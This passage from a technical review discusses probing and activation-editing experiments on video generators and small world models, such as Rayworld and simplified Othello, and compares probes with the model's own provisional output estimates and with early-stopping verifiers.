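where c depends on the direction. If the sizes of the pushes are evenly spaced from zero, α and α² have a correlation of about 0.97 whatever the value of c. The reported correlation is therefore what one would expect from a random direction to which the predictions are at all sensitive. Zhang's controls apply only to the probes, and there is no random-direction control for the pushes.

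At the largest push reported, the paddle direction changed the predictions by 0.033 and the ball directions by 0.002. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle. Both changes are small compared with the effect of replacing the picture code for the corner that shows the score and bricks, which exceeded 1. Pushing in random directions would show whether 0.002 is more than an arbitrary direction produces. This check matters because, in Liu and Chen's models of moving objects, removing a random direction did slightly more harm than removing the one for hidden objects.

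The KL divergence also can't show whether the intended change happened. After a push that should move the ball to the right, the predicted codes might place the ball further right, omit it or change the score. Decoding the codes into a picture would show which of these happened. Where the world's true rules are available, researchers can also compare the edited prediction with what a simulator computes from the edited state.

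### Corrupting one block at a time

Other experiments disturb part of the network without aiming for a particular value. Esmati and colleagues generated a video from the recovered noise of each of 180 possible IntPhys clips, then generated it again while corrupting the output h of one transformer block at every denoising step:

h̃ = h + 0.5 σ(h) ε,

where ε is random noise and σ(h) is the spread of the values within each token. To score the damage, they ran the sampler backwards on the new video and applied their plausibility probes halfway along the path. A block's score is the average increase in the probes' preference for "impossible".

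In Wan, corrupting blocks 0 to 8 had the strongest effect, peaking around blocks 3 to 5. In CogVideoX, the first few blocks mattered most, and the effect then dropped and partly recovered in later blocks. LTX was more sensitive in its first and last blocks than in the middle. In all three models, the most sensitive blocks were not the ones where plausibility was easiest to read. Esmati and colleagues suggest that the networks establish physical structure early and pass it on, and that it becomes easy to read only in the middle blocks.

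That explanation may be right, but early damage has a simpler cause. Each block's output carries forward the output of all earlier blocks, so noise added after block 3 of 30 reaches 26 more blocks. Any property of the video, including colour and sharpness, might be most sensitive to noise there, and no such property served as a control.

The score is the larger weakness. The probes learned from clean, rendered clips, so they may classify a video as impossible because it flickers or looks distorted. Esmati and colleagues acknowledge that the score may inherit the probes' biases. People could rate the videos separately for physics and picture quality, which would show whether some blocks affect one more than the other. Removing the probe's own direction at the most readable block would test more directly whether the readable signal contributes to the video.

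### Removing attention to nearby tokens

Each attention step in V-JEPA 2 has several heads, which run in parallel and each have their own pattern of passing information between tokens. About a third of the way through the network, where plausibility becomes readable, some heads begin to attend mostly to nearby tokens. Joseph and colleagues set the attention weights between nearby tokens to zero in these layers and rescaled the others. They then measured direction, plausibility and, as a control, the classification of ImageNet photographs, which requires no motion.

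In the table, a time step is the two frames that one token covers.

| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | IntPhys accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 1 patch | 0.96 | 71.4% | 33.8% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Combined, 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

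The combined removal destroys most of the information about direction but lowers the photograph classification score by only 0.6 points. This is the clearest check on damage to the model among the video-model interventions described here. Removing either kind of attention alone leaves the direction information nearly intact, so the network can probably compute direction from either neighbouring places or neighbouring moments, but needs at least one of them.

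For plausibility, the attention that matters is local only in space. Removing attention within one patch lowers accuracy by 7 points, whereas removing it within one time step lowers accuracy by 2. Accuracy falls to chance only when the removal extends to three time steps, which covers 69% of all token pairs in a clip of eight time steps. Removing the same attention in other layers, or an equal amount of distant attention in these layers, would show whether nearby attention matters more at this depth than elsewhere, or more than distant attention does. These results also show what the encoder needs to compute a property, but not whether the predictor uses that property.

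### How a ball can end up hanging in the air

In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for how a generator comes to give an object the wrong path. They prompted the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan model with a basketball falling onto a wooden floor and bouncing. To see where the model was placing the ball, they recorded how strongly each token attended to the word "basketball". Early in denoising, each latent frame had several candidate regions for the ball, but by about the fifth of 50 steps these had narrowed to a single path.

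They then sorted the heads that bring in the text by how quickly each head's attention settled on the ball's final path and by an estimate of how much the head contributed to the predicted latent there. Switching off the few heads that scored high on both made the path collapse. Switching off heads that showed the path just as clearly but had a low estimated contribution shifted the ball's starting position slightly and left the path unchanged, so the model hardly needed those heads to draw it.

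Switching off the many heads that didn't show the path, except those in the first two layers, served as a control. It changed the ball's size a little but not its motion. Li and colleagues judged the effects by looking at the videos, and report the same pattern for most of the other prompts and seeds they tried.

Attention between video tokens selects among the candidate regions. Wan encodes a token's position by rotating its query and key through angles that depend on its row, column and frame. If two tokens have the same content, the match between them weakens as they get farther apart in the picture. Each region therefore attends mostly to the same place in other frames. This works for a stationary object such as a wall, but not for a falling ball, whose position changes from frame to frame.

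In one failed video, the ball bounces in mid-air and stops there. Each candidate region's score measures how strongly it and regions in other frames attend to each other. At the second denoising step, the leading candidate in latent frame 14 was a low region where a falling ball could plausibly be. One step later, a higher region had overtaken it, with a score of 0.33 against 0.21. By then, latent frame 10 had a clear leading region at about the same height, with a score of 0.63, and this raised the scores of nearby regions in other frames.

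To test this account, Li and colleagues reduced the rotation for height and width during the first five steps, so that attention fell off less with distance. On 343 prompts, the share of videos that passed a test of physical common sense rose from 29% to 40%. In a version fine-tuned on videos of physical events, it rose from 36% to 42%. The videos also followed their prompts slightly more often. But rewriting the prompts in more detail alone raised the share to 44%, and combining this with the reduced rotation raised it to 59%. The improvement fits the account, but wider attention could also help motion in ways unrelated to an early wrong choice.

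If the account is right, a model's activations can briefly favour a better position for the ball than the one it finally draws. This would not show that the model has knowledge of the correct path. With up to five candidate positions in a frame, one will sometimes be sensible by luck, and the researchers had no simulator record of where the ball should have been.

The timing also matters for probes. Under Wan's default schedule, the latent is still about 98% noise after five of 50 steps. To catch such a reversal, researchers would have to record activations during those five steps, while a video is going wrong. Many of the probing results come from t = 0.5, long after the model has settled on a path. A position probe at that noise level would most likely place the ball in mid-air, just as the frames do.

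## Small models trained in worlds whose true state is known

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained small models in worlds that a short program can compute exactly, then tested interventions on the models. They changed the true state of a world, tried to make the same change inside the model, and checked whether the model's next prediction matched what the changed world would show. A property that passes this test is editable.

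### Two discs seen as a line of pixels

Their main world, Rayworld, is two-dimensional. A fixed observer looks into an area that widens with distance. Two discs move through this area in straight lines at constant speed for 40 frames, without touching each other or the walls. The observer sends out 128 rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it meets, or 0 if it meets none. Each frame is therefore a single line of 128 pixels.

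The true state s consists of eight numbers, the position and velocity of each disc, and it follows two simple rules:

s_{t+1} = A s_t and o_t = render(s_t),

where A adds each disc's velocity to its position and o_t is the frame. The frames never show depth directly. A model can infer it only because a nearer disc covers more rays and can block the view of the other one.

In a variant called blink, each disc also vanishes at random for 1 to 12 frames. A pixel at the edge signals when a disc is about to vanish and when it is about to return, but the model has to retain the disc's position while it is invisible. Other variants use only 5, 8 or 16 rays and larger discs.

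For comparison, Brodjian and colleagues used Othello, where earlier researchers had both decoded and edited the board inside a transformer. In the standard game, a player must enclose a line of the opponent's tokens, which then change colour. They simplified the rules in three ways:

- Adjacent placement with flipping: a player may place a token next to any token of their own colour. Enclosed tokens still flip, but this happens to only 0.27 tokens per move instead of 2.2.
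- Adjacent placement without flipping: a token keeps its colour for the whole game.
- Standard placement without flipping: every game fills the same chequered pattern in a different order, so the square alone determines a token's colour.

Every model is a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters, trained on the same schedule. A difference between two Rayworld variants, or between two Othello variants, therefore comes from the world and not from the network's design. The Rayworld and Othello models also differ in their input and output layers, but a Rayworld model that read and predicted frames as tokens, the way the Othello models handle moves, gave the same pattern of results. Weak prediction can't explain failed edits, because every model closed at least 99% of the gap between a guess that ignores the history and the best possible prediction.

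### Scores from an untrained network

The table gives the R² of probes for the eight numbers of Rayworld's state. The nonlinear probe has one hidden layer of 128 units.

| What the probe had to work with | Standard, linear | Standard, nonlinear | Blink, linear | Blink, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames so far | 0.305 | 0.885 | 0.216 | 0.809 |
| Untrained network | 0.738 | 0.945 | 0.608 | 0.870 |
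| Trained network | 0.872 | 0.973 | 0.907 | 0.979 |

Linear probes recover the state from both trained networks far better than from the frames, so the state is decodable by the usual standard. This is less impressive because a nonlinear probe can also recover nearly all of the state from the untrained network, whose random attention weights still mix earlier frames into the activation at the current one. In the standard world, training reduces the variance that this probe fails to explain only from 5.5% to 2.7%.

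In blink, training reduces the probe's error from 13.0% to 2.1%. A probe can find a visible disc from the latest frame, but the network has to carry a hidden disc's position forward from earlier frames, which a network with random weights does poorly. Hidden objects are therefore a better test of what a network has learned. The table probably understates the difference, because each disc is hidden only about a fifth of the time and the scores average over all frames. Scoring the frames with a hidden disc separately would measure memory more directly.

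### Three ways to set a position

To test editing, Brodjian and colleagues moved one disc to a random free place at step 20 and left both velocities unchanged. They then tried three ways of making the same change to h, the activation at the latest frame after a chosen layer.

The first way uses the linear probe, ŝ = W h + b, in reverse:

h* = h + α W⁺ (s* − ŝ),

where s* is the new state, α the strength of the push and W⁺ the pseudoinverse of W. At α = 1 this is the smallest change after which the probe gives exactly s*.

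Gradient steering uses the nonlinear probe f. It changes h in 100 small steps, each of which brings the probe's answer closer to the new state:

h ← h − η ∇_h L(f(h), s*),

where L is the probe's error and η the step size. It repeats this at every later layer.

The learned map works in the opposite direction from a probe. A small network g learns to predict the activation from the true state, and its output replaces the activation altogether:

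h* = g(s*).

The researchers fitted the probes and the map on about 1.2 million ordinary pairs of states and activations, without any examples of edits.

For each edit, the simulator supplies the next frame of the changed world and the next frame of the unchanged one. On the pixels where these differ, d_edit is the typical error of the model's prediction against the changed world and d_uned its error against the unchanged one. The score is

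Edit Index = (d_uned − d_edit) / (d_uned + d_edit).

If the prediction is off by 0.10 from the changed world and by 0.40 from the unchanged one, the Edit Index is (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.40 + 0.10) = +0.60. A perfect edit scores +1, and a prediction that exactly matches the unchanged world scores −1. A score near 0 means that the prediction is about equally far from both worlds. This would also happen if the disc vanished from the frame, so a score near 0 doesn't show that the disc has moved halfway.

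Edit Fidelity covers the whole frame, so it also registers damage elsewhere:

Edit Fidelity = 1 − (error after the edit) / (error without the edit),

with both errors measured against the changed world. It is 1 for a perfect frame, 0 if the edit made the prediction no better, and negative if it made the prediction worse. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if its Edit Index is at least +0.4 and its Edit Fidelity at least 0.25. Zhang's pushes in IRIS had no such check on whether the intended change occurred.

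### High probe scores and failed edits

The table gives the Edit Index for each method at its best setting, with Edit Fidelity in brackets. The probe score is R² for Rayworld and the share of a simple guesser's errors that the probe avoids for Othello.

| World | Linear probe score | Linear probe in reverse | Gradient steering | Learned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rayworld, standard | 0.872 | −0.10 (0.04) | −0.16 (0.04) | +0.59 (0.66) |
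| Rayworld, blink | 0.907 | +0.02 (0.01) | −0.09 (0.02) | +0.51 (0.55) |
| Othello, standard | 0.975 | +0.82 (0.70) | +0.83 (0.72) | +0.81 (0.62) |
| Othello, adjacent placement | 0.947 | +0.35 (0.17) | −0.06 (0.21) | +0.66 (0.49) |
| Othello, adjacent, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 (0.19) | −0.96 (−0.01) | −0.03 (0.26) |
| Othello, standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 (0.00) | −0.97 (−0.01) | −0.93 (−0.01) |

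Both probe-based methods fail in Rayworld, although the probes score well. At α = 1, the linear probe gives the disc's new position exactly, but the predicted frame hardly changes. Kneifl and colleagues blamed their failed pushes on averaging over tokens. That can't be the reason here, because Rayworld's models represent each frame by a single vector.

Making positions easier to see didn't improve the probe-based edits. When Brodjian and colleagues shaded the discs so that every small movement changed the pixels, the linear probe's score rose to 0.96. With five observers around the scene, it rose to 0.98. The edits still scored between −0.19 and +0.02 in both worlds.

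Describing the state in terms of the picture helped. The researchers grouped all positions that light up the same rays and fitted new probes for where a disc appears in the frame and how wide it looks. With 8 rays, gradient steering improved from −0.07 to +0.46. An evenly spaced grid of positions, which ignores the picture, gave +0.35 to +0.39, so much of the gain came simply from using categories. The rest of the gain suggests that the model tracks a disc's appearance more than its place in space. Something similar may apply to Wan, where probes for a ball's speed depended partly on its motion across the image.

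The Othello rows show even more clearly how little a probe score predicts about whether edits will work. Where the square determines the colour, a linear probe reads the colour perfectly, even on an untrained network. Yet every edit fails, because no training game contained a token of the other colour on that square and the model had no reason to represent colour separately. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, had already found that the effect of edits in standard Othello depends on the layer and the size of the model.

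However, a failed edit doesn't prove that an edit is impossible. With adjacent placement and no flipping, the learned map scores −0.03 when fitted on all steps of the game but +0.86 when fitted only at step 20. The step-20 map also works at nearby even steps but fails at odd ones, when the other player is to move. The network apparently encodes the board differently depending on whose turn it is, so a single map can't work for both players' turns.

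### What the learned map writes

The results for individual layers suggest that the learned map succeeds for some reason other than the Rayworld model holding the discs' positions in a form the probes missed.

In standard Othello, the learned map succeeds only after layers 4 and 5. Brodjian and colleagues also stopped the last two layers from attending to earlier moves, and the prediction loss rose by 0.013 nats. Doing the same from layer 5 onwards raised the loss by at least 0.258 nats. The network seems to compute the board state by about its middle layers, then compute the legal moves from that state without attending to earlier moves.

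Rayworld's model has no such stage. The map's Edit Index rises steadily, from −0.23 at the input to +0.59 after layer 6. When the researchers sent activations from the middle of the network straight to the output layer, a rough version of the next frame appeared after layer 3 and most of the frame after layer 5. They conclude that the model builds the next frame gradually, and that the map works by writing an approximation of this partly built frame.

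One of their controls supports this reading but also limits what the +0.59 can show. They trained a separate network, the same size as the map, to draw frames directly from the true state, and its frames scored +0.61. So the map may do most of the drawing itself, with the remaining layers only finishing the frame. It could do this even if the model had no usable record of position.

Copying the activation from a run in which the model had seen the moved disc all along gave +0.91. So a single vector can set the position almost exactly, but neither the probes nor the map yields that vector.

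The editing score for blink is even weaker evidence about hidden discs, because Brodjian and colleagues dropped every edit that changed fewer than two pixels of the next frame. Moving a disc that stays hidden changes no pixels, so the test covers only discs that are visible in the next frame, including a few that are just reappearing. Unlike the probe result for blink, the editing result therefore mostly does not concern memory.

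### The least a predictor has to remember

Brodjian and colleagues turned to a theory of optimal prediction to explain why some worlds are editable and others are not. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) put two histories into the same group, called a causal state, if both histories give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the whole history, and no smaller summary is as good.

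Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*: an endless sequence that repeats 0, 1 and then a random digit. After two zeros in a row, the next digit must be 1, because the first zero must have been the random digit. Once a predictor knows its place in the cycle, it can forget every digit it has seen, because they no longer help it predict what follows. There are then three causal states, one for each place in the cycle.

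Many worlds also respond to inputs from outside, such as a player's action or a change of camera. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extended the definition to these. Two histories x and x′ share a causal state if

P(future frames | x, u) = P(future frames | x′, u) for every possible series of future inputs u.

If a lid closes over the ball in the box and never opens again in any continuation, the future frames are the same whether or not the box holds a ball. The histories with and without the ball then belong to one causal state, and a perfect predictor can discard information about the ball. If the box sometimes opens, the futures differ and the predictor has to distinguish the two histories. The same is true if users can open the box, even if few do.

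Xie and Alanwar trained V-JEPA 2 predictors on scenes of moving objects that contained no boxes. The predictors learned to continue hidden motion under every type of mask, but they predicted a ball inside a closed box in only 5–18% of scenes.

A good predictor therefore doesn't need a simulator's full state. What can be inferred about that state from the history is enough for prediction, and the causal state may be coarser still. In standard Othello, where flips make the board a complicated function of the moves, there may be no summary simpler than the board that predicts equally well. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that Rayworld allows a summary simpler than its full state.

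Their explanation is probably incomplete. The definition determines which histories a predictor must tell apart, but not how it should encode the difference. With 128 rays, a visible disc's place and width in the frame carry almost the same information as its position in space, so accurate prediction does not favor encoding spatial coordinates. A model could therefore make every necessary distinction and still have no linear representation of those coordinates that a probe could be used to change.

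Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that transformers can also work without building a summary, because attention lets them look up earlier inputs when needed. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan until the top prediction was always a legal turn. If such a model kept only a summary of where the taxi was, it would give the same continuation for any two routes that reached the same crossing and had the same destination. It did so in 65% of cases, and in 71% when it was also trained to predict its own next activation.

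### Withholding the viewpoint

The definition suggests that a model will keep more of the state if a single summary must support predictions for more possible next inputs. Brodjian and colleagues therefore rendered each Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint and withheld the next viewpoint until the model had processed the current frame. The step that drew the next frame could read only the activations formed before the viewpoint was known, so those activations had to contain the information needed to draw the frame from any possible viewpoint.

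The table gives the Edit Index for positions in space.

| Rays | Viewpoint | What the drawing step can read | Linear probe in reverse | Gradient steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Fixed | All frames so far | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| 8 | Changing | Only the latest frame's activations | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| 8 | Changing | All frames so far | −0.79 | −0.61 |
| 128 | Fixed | All frames so far | −0.02 | −0.10 |
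| 128 | Changing | Only the latest frame's activations | +0.20 | +0.14 |

Both probe-based methods now count as successful with 8 rays, and they improve but still fail with 128. The third row shows that changing viewpoints are not enough. If the drawing step can read the whole history, it can compute the view from the old frames once the viewpoint is known, and the edited activation loses its influence.

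The successful models had both an unknown viewpoint and a restricted view of the past, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. The restriction alone might make edits easier, because all information about the discs then has to pass through the activations that the researchers edit. A model with a fixed viewpoint and the same restriction would show how much the changing viewpoints contribute.

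When researchers know the true state, they can also train a model to predict it. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), transformers trained to predict the state of a Rubik's cube responded more reliably to probe-based edits than models without this training. Ordinary video has no record of the true state to train on.

### From small worlds to large video models

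The survey *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls most large video generators stateless because they keep the sequence of past frames instead of a separate state that they update. In this respect they resemble the Rayworld model. A generator that can attend to every earlier frame can use those frames directly instead of relying on a summary, as can the models in the third row of the table. There is therefore reason to expect that a probe might find an object's position in such a generator, but that pushing the activations along the probe's direction would not move the object.

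Scale may not change this. Brodjian and colleagues argue that their models already predict almost as well as possible, so a larger one would gain nothing from distinctions that prediction doesn't require. But large video models are much further from that limit, and varied footage probably requires more distinctions than two discs do. Large video models also learn many kinds of scene at once, which may affect how they represent simple ones. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one transformer on several Othello variants. It used largely the same board representation for all of them, and probes fitted on one variant could be used to edit the representation in another. A video model might likewise use a representation learned from demanding scenes in simple ones, though nobody has tested this.

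The argument applies only loosely to a diffusion transformer like Wan, because causal states concern what a model must carry from the past into the future, and Wan processes all the frames of a clip together. It applies better to generators that work in chunks and respond to camera controls. Their users choose the next viewpoint, which should favour a fuller state, but a complete attention cache keeps the earlier frames available and so removes the pressure to build one. The theory also allows a model to freeze events that are off screen, as the generators tested by Ma and colleagues usually did. The model loses little by doing this if its training videos rarely return to a process that has continued out of view.

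Making an edit last is harder still. In Rayworld, in a set of 32 cases, the learned map scored +0.61 on the first frame but −0.63 on the next. The model was relying on the old frames again, and these still showed the disc on its original path. The edit lasted only after Brodjian and colleagues rebuilt the earlier frames to agree with it, which they could do because straight-line motion is easy to run backwards.

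A recurrent network cannot look back at earlier frames. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained one with 192 hidden units on two colliding discs. They changed a disc's velocity with a single edit to the hidden state, restricted to four directions, and the network continued the new path for 12 steps without further input. The procedure met their criteria in two of three newly trained networks, while random edits of the same size failed in all three. Position edits failed the checks for specificity. The network had an easier task than a video model, because it received noisy coordinates instead of pictures and its training data included the same kind of velocity change.

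Transformers can also hold an editable state when it helps them predict their training data. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on symbols produced by two interacting random processes. Linear probes recovered the probabilities that an ideal observer of the symbols would assign to each process's hidden states, with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the probabilities for one process with those from another sequence moved the predictions about 98% of the way to the correct new ones. For some other processes, the predictions did not respond to such edits. Unlike a disc in Rayworld, the hidden states here never appear in the output, and the best estimate of them can depend on a long stretch of symbols, which may be why the network computes and keeps that estimate. If so, a video model would be more likely to hold an editable record of an object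 that is often out of sight than of one it can find again in the latest frame.

A model can predict the next state incorrectly even when probes can easily read its current state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrated this with a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They gave a planner the exact state but added errors to the rule that predicts the next one. Probes still recovered every state perfectly, but the predictions went wrong and the planner performed worse. They found a similar gap between probe accuracy and prediction accuracy in three trained world models. Nonlinear probes recovered positions well and velocities less well, particularly in models that learned from pixels. When these models predicted the motion of the cart and pole without new frames, their predictions diverged from the true path within 30 steps, or 0.6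 seconds.

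## What a probe adds to watching the video

Someone overseeing a video world model can already watch its videos and run a tracking program on them. A probe is worth using only if it reveals something they couldn't learn from the videos with similar effort. Most of the studies described so far compared their probes with the model's input or with an untrained network. Those baselines show what the network has computed, but not what an overseer would gain from the probe.

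A diffusion model's output includes its provisional estimate of the finished video at every denoising step. Ghorbani used this estimate as the baseline for models that generate human movement, aiming to show that the models contain physical knowledge missing from their output. The result was mostly negative.

### Reading the model's own estimate first

Ghorbani studied MDM, in versions with 50 and 1,000 denoising steps, and a second model called MotionDiffuse. With every version, Ghorbani generated 12 six-second motions for each of 250 prompts, such as "a person jumps forward", added a second set of prompts about jumping, and calculated three properties from the joints of the finished motions:

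- Balance is the distance from the edge of the area under the feet to the point c + v / √(g/h). Here c is the body's centre of mass projected onto the floor, v its horizontal velocity, g gravity and h its height, so the point allows for where the body is heading.
- Flight means that no foot is touching the ground.
- The fall rate is the body's downward acceleration during a jump, which should be 9.81 m/s².

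A conditional probe measures how much the activations add to the estimate from the same denoising step. One readout predicts the final property from the estimate alone, and another predicts it from the estimate and a layer's activations together:

gain = R²(estimate and activations) − R²(estimate).

The same comparison can be expressed as usable information, ½ ln[(1 − R²(estimate)) / (1 − R²(estimate and activations))], measured in nats.

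Ghorbani tuned both readouts the same way, using a separate set of prompts to choose between ridge regression and small nonlinear networks. The combined readout could also leave out the activations if they didn't help on those prompts. Without that option, it might have scored worse simply because it had more inputs to fit.

The table reports R² for balance and fall rate, and the area under the ROC curve for flight, all measured a fifth of the way through denoising.

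| Property | Model | Calculated from the estimate | Linear probe on a layer | Tuned readout of the estimate | Tuned readout of estimate and layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | MDM, 50 steps | 0.784 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Balance | MDM, 1,000 steps | 0.655 | 0.720 | 0.779 | 0.777 |
| Balance | MotionDiffuse | 0.124 | 0.620 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Flight | MDM, 50 steps | 0.876 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.972 |
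| Flight | MotionDiffuse | 0.778 | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Fall rate | MDM, 50 steps | 0.152 | 0.374 | 0.351 | 0.428 |
| Fall rate | MDM, 1,000 steps | 0.161 | 0.273 | 0.287 | 0.363 |
| Fall rate | MotionDiffuse | 0.289 | 0.326 | 0.365 | 0.390 |

For balance and flight, the layers' advantage over the estimate in the first two columns of scores disappears once a trained readout is applied to the estimate as well. Those two columns alone therefore don't show that the layers contain information the estimate lacks. The effect is most striking for MotionDiffuse, whose input at this stage is almost pure noise. Balance calculated directly from its estimate scores only 0.124, but a trained readout of the same estimate reaches 0.823.

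A gain of zero could also mean that the method is too insensitive to detect a small one. To check this, Ghorbani hid an artificial signal worth 0.005 in the activations, and the conditional probe for balance detected it. For flight, the overall score was too close to its maximum to show the signal. A score that compares only motions from the same prompt at the same moment did show it, and by that score the real activations added nothing.

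The fall rate of jumps is the exception. In both versions of MDM, adding the activations to the estimate raises R² by nearly 0.08. The fall rates have a standard deviation of 2.24 m/s², so in the 50-step version the typical error drops from about 1.80 to 1.69 m/s². The gain shrinks to 0.043 at 40% of denoising and to less than 0.02 by 60%. The gain in MotionDiffuse was small and disappeared in one of two refits.

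The gain had to disappear by the end, because Ghorbani calculated every label from the finished motion. This design tests whether the activations reveal the model's output before the estimate does. It can't detect a fact missing from the output, such as the position of a ball that the model fails to draw, because the label would omit it too.

### What the video studies leave open

Nobody appears to have applied a conditional probe to a video generator. Kneifl and colleagues compared their probes with the noised latent and the first frame, and Esmati and colleagues compared theirs with the clean latent. Neither group decoded the model's provisional estimate of the video. When Wan receives a simulated clip at t = 0.5, that estimate probably shows the ball quite clearly, and a tracking program could use it to measure the ball's speed and fall. The gravity probe's large lead over the noised input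 therefore doesn't show that an overseer would learn more from the probe than from the provisional video.

The amount of training data can also change which method scores higher. With only 25 training prompts, balance calculated directly from MDM's estimate scored 0.783, compared with 0.757 for a trained readout of the estimate and 0.617 for a trained readout of the layer. With 200 prompts, both trained readouts scored higher than the calculation. The video studies often had only a few hundred clips, so their comparisons could change with more data.

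Ghorbani's own test on video covered only the clean latent, where a linear probe could read plausibility from the size of local changes between frames. The location of these changes matters. Averaged over the whole frame, they are at most 3% larger in impossible videos, and using only the largest change gives chance accuracy. *GEOPHYS* (2026) applies a similar idea to finished frames, tracking how the features of an ordinary image encoder change from frame to frame, with no training on video. This kind of checker needs no access to the generator, so it would be a sensible baseline for any plausibility probe.

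Some evidence from self-driving research points the other way. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026) generated 16 candidate paths for each traffic scene and used a linear probe to pick one after the first denoising step. They compared this with picking the candidate whose provisional path was best at that step, which requires knowing the right answer. The probe's choice was better in three of four settings. In one of those three, a randomly chosen path ended up 3.76 metres from the recorded one on average, compared with 3.41 for the best provisional path and 3.09 for the probe's choice.

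This comparison corresponds to the "calculated from the estimate" column in Ghorbani's table. A trained readout could learn how a provisional path changes during denoising, but nobody fitted one to that path. In the same setting, a nonlinear readout of the starting noise reached 3.26 metres before any denoising. Part of the probe's advantage may therefore come simply from using a trained readout.

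A probe for a hidden object has to be compared with what a person could infer from the video, including the earlier frames. A person who saw a ball roll behind a box can usually work out where it is, so a probe that finds it there adds little. The probe would add more if the ball bounced several times out of sight. It would also add more if the model represented the ball in a different place from where the person would expect it, because the next frames may depend on the model's representation.

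### Dropping candidates before they are finished

Reading a probe early in generation can save computation even if the finished video would reveal the same thing. Tang and colleagues' linear plausibility probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.638 on generated videos. To choose among candidates, they replaced it with a verifier, a network of roughly a million weights that reads the activations after layer 10 and can compare each moment with earlier ones. They trained it on human ratings of videos made by the same generator. On held-out videos it scored 0.684 for CogVideoX-2B, 0.660 for the 5-billion-parameter version and 0.657 for Wan, compared with 0.554, 0.488 and 0.627 for the denoising loss used in *LikePhys*.

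The method starts four videos from different noise samples. After 20 of 50 steps, the verifier removes the two with the lowest scores, and after 30 steps it removes one more. This takes 4 × 20 + 2 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 120 passes through the network, compared with 200 to finish all four. On CogVideoX-2B, the time per prompt fell by 37%, from 778 to 490 seconds, compared with 204 seconds for a single video.

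Tang and colleagues then scored the results on PhyGenBench, a set of 160 prompts about physical laws that uses automatic judges.

| Method | CogVideoX-2B | CogVideoX-5B | Wan 2.1 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video | 0.370 | 0.363 | 0.569 |
| Four started, dropped at random | 0.490 | – | – |
| Four started, dropped by the verifier | 0.515 | 0.365 | 0.612 |
| Four finished, best chosen by the verifier | 0.515 | – | – |
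| Dropped by the verifier, with steering | – | 0.496 | 0.606 |

Dropping candidate videos early did no worse than finishing all four. It is less clear how much the verifier contributes. Tang and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.370 to 0.490 to starting several videos, but a video left after random removal is, on average, no better than one generated alone. The rise must have another cause, and an obvious possibility is that the 0.370 comes from the benchmark's original publication rather than from their own runs.

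That leaves a gain of 0.025 for the verifier. If scores for individual prompts vary by about 0.3, an average over 160 prompts has a standard error of about 0.024, so the gain could be chance. Results on the other two models also suggest this. On CogVideoX-5B, the scores of kept and dropped candidates differed visibly but the result improved by only 0.002, while on Wan the scores almost overlapped and the result improved by 0.043. Tang and colleagues again credit Wan's gain to the variety of candidates, but variety can't help without a way to choose among them.

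Tang and colleagues fitted their original linear probes to rated videos from several generators, and activations differed more between generators than between plausible and implausible videos. Probes fitted and tested on videos from the same generator scored 0.611 on average, but only 0.538 when tested on videos from a different generator. Tang and colleagues therefore trained a separate verifier for each model. An overseer would have to do the same after every change of generator, using new human ratings.

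The other control is for visual quality, since raters may mark a video as implausible because it looks bad. A probe given only VQAScore, an automatic measure of how well pictures match their prompt, reached 0.555. Removing the part of the activations that varied linearly with VQAScore left the plausibility probe almost unchanged. But VQAScore is a rough measure of quality and may miss flicker or distorted shapes, which could still account for some of the signal.

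Between the two checks, Tang and colleagues also steered the video by adjusting the latent in the direction that raised the verifier's score. This had a larger effect, lifting CogVideoX-5B from 0.365 to 0.496. An outside judge measured the improvement, which avoids the circularity of some earlier steering results. On Wan, the judge detected no difference from steering in 157 of 160 comparisons. Adjustments of equal size in random directions would show whether the verifier's direction matters on CogVideoX-5B. Tang and colleagues kept the adjustments small because a video can raise the verifier's score without becoming more plausible. More generally, training a model against a probe can make the probe uninformative.

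The verifier was not compared with a judge of the provisional video, a comparison Ghorbani recommends for any study of early removal. In the motion models, the most common fault was floating, where the body hovers above the ground. An untrained rule, "stop if the estimate already shows floating", did about as well as a probe trained on a layer.

Ghorbani also calculated how much a perfect early detector could save. Suppose a share p of samples fail, an early check costs a fraction τ of a full run, and each prompt gets at most two attempts. Finishing the first sample and then checking it costs 1 + p runs on average. Stopping the failures early saves (1 − τ) p of this, so the proportion saved is

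(1 − τ) p / (1 + p).

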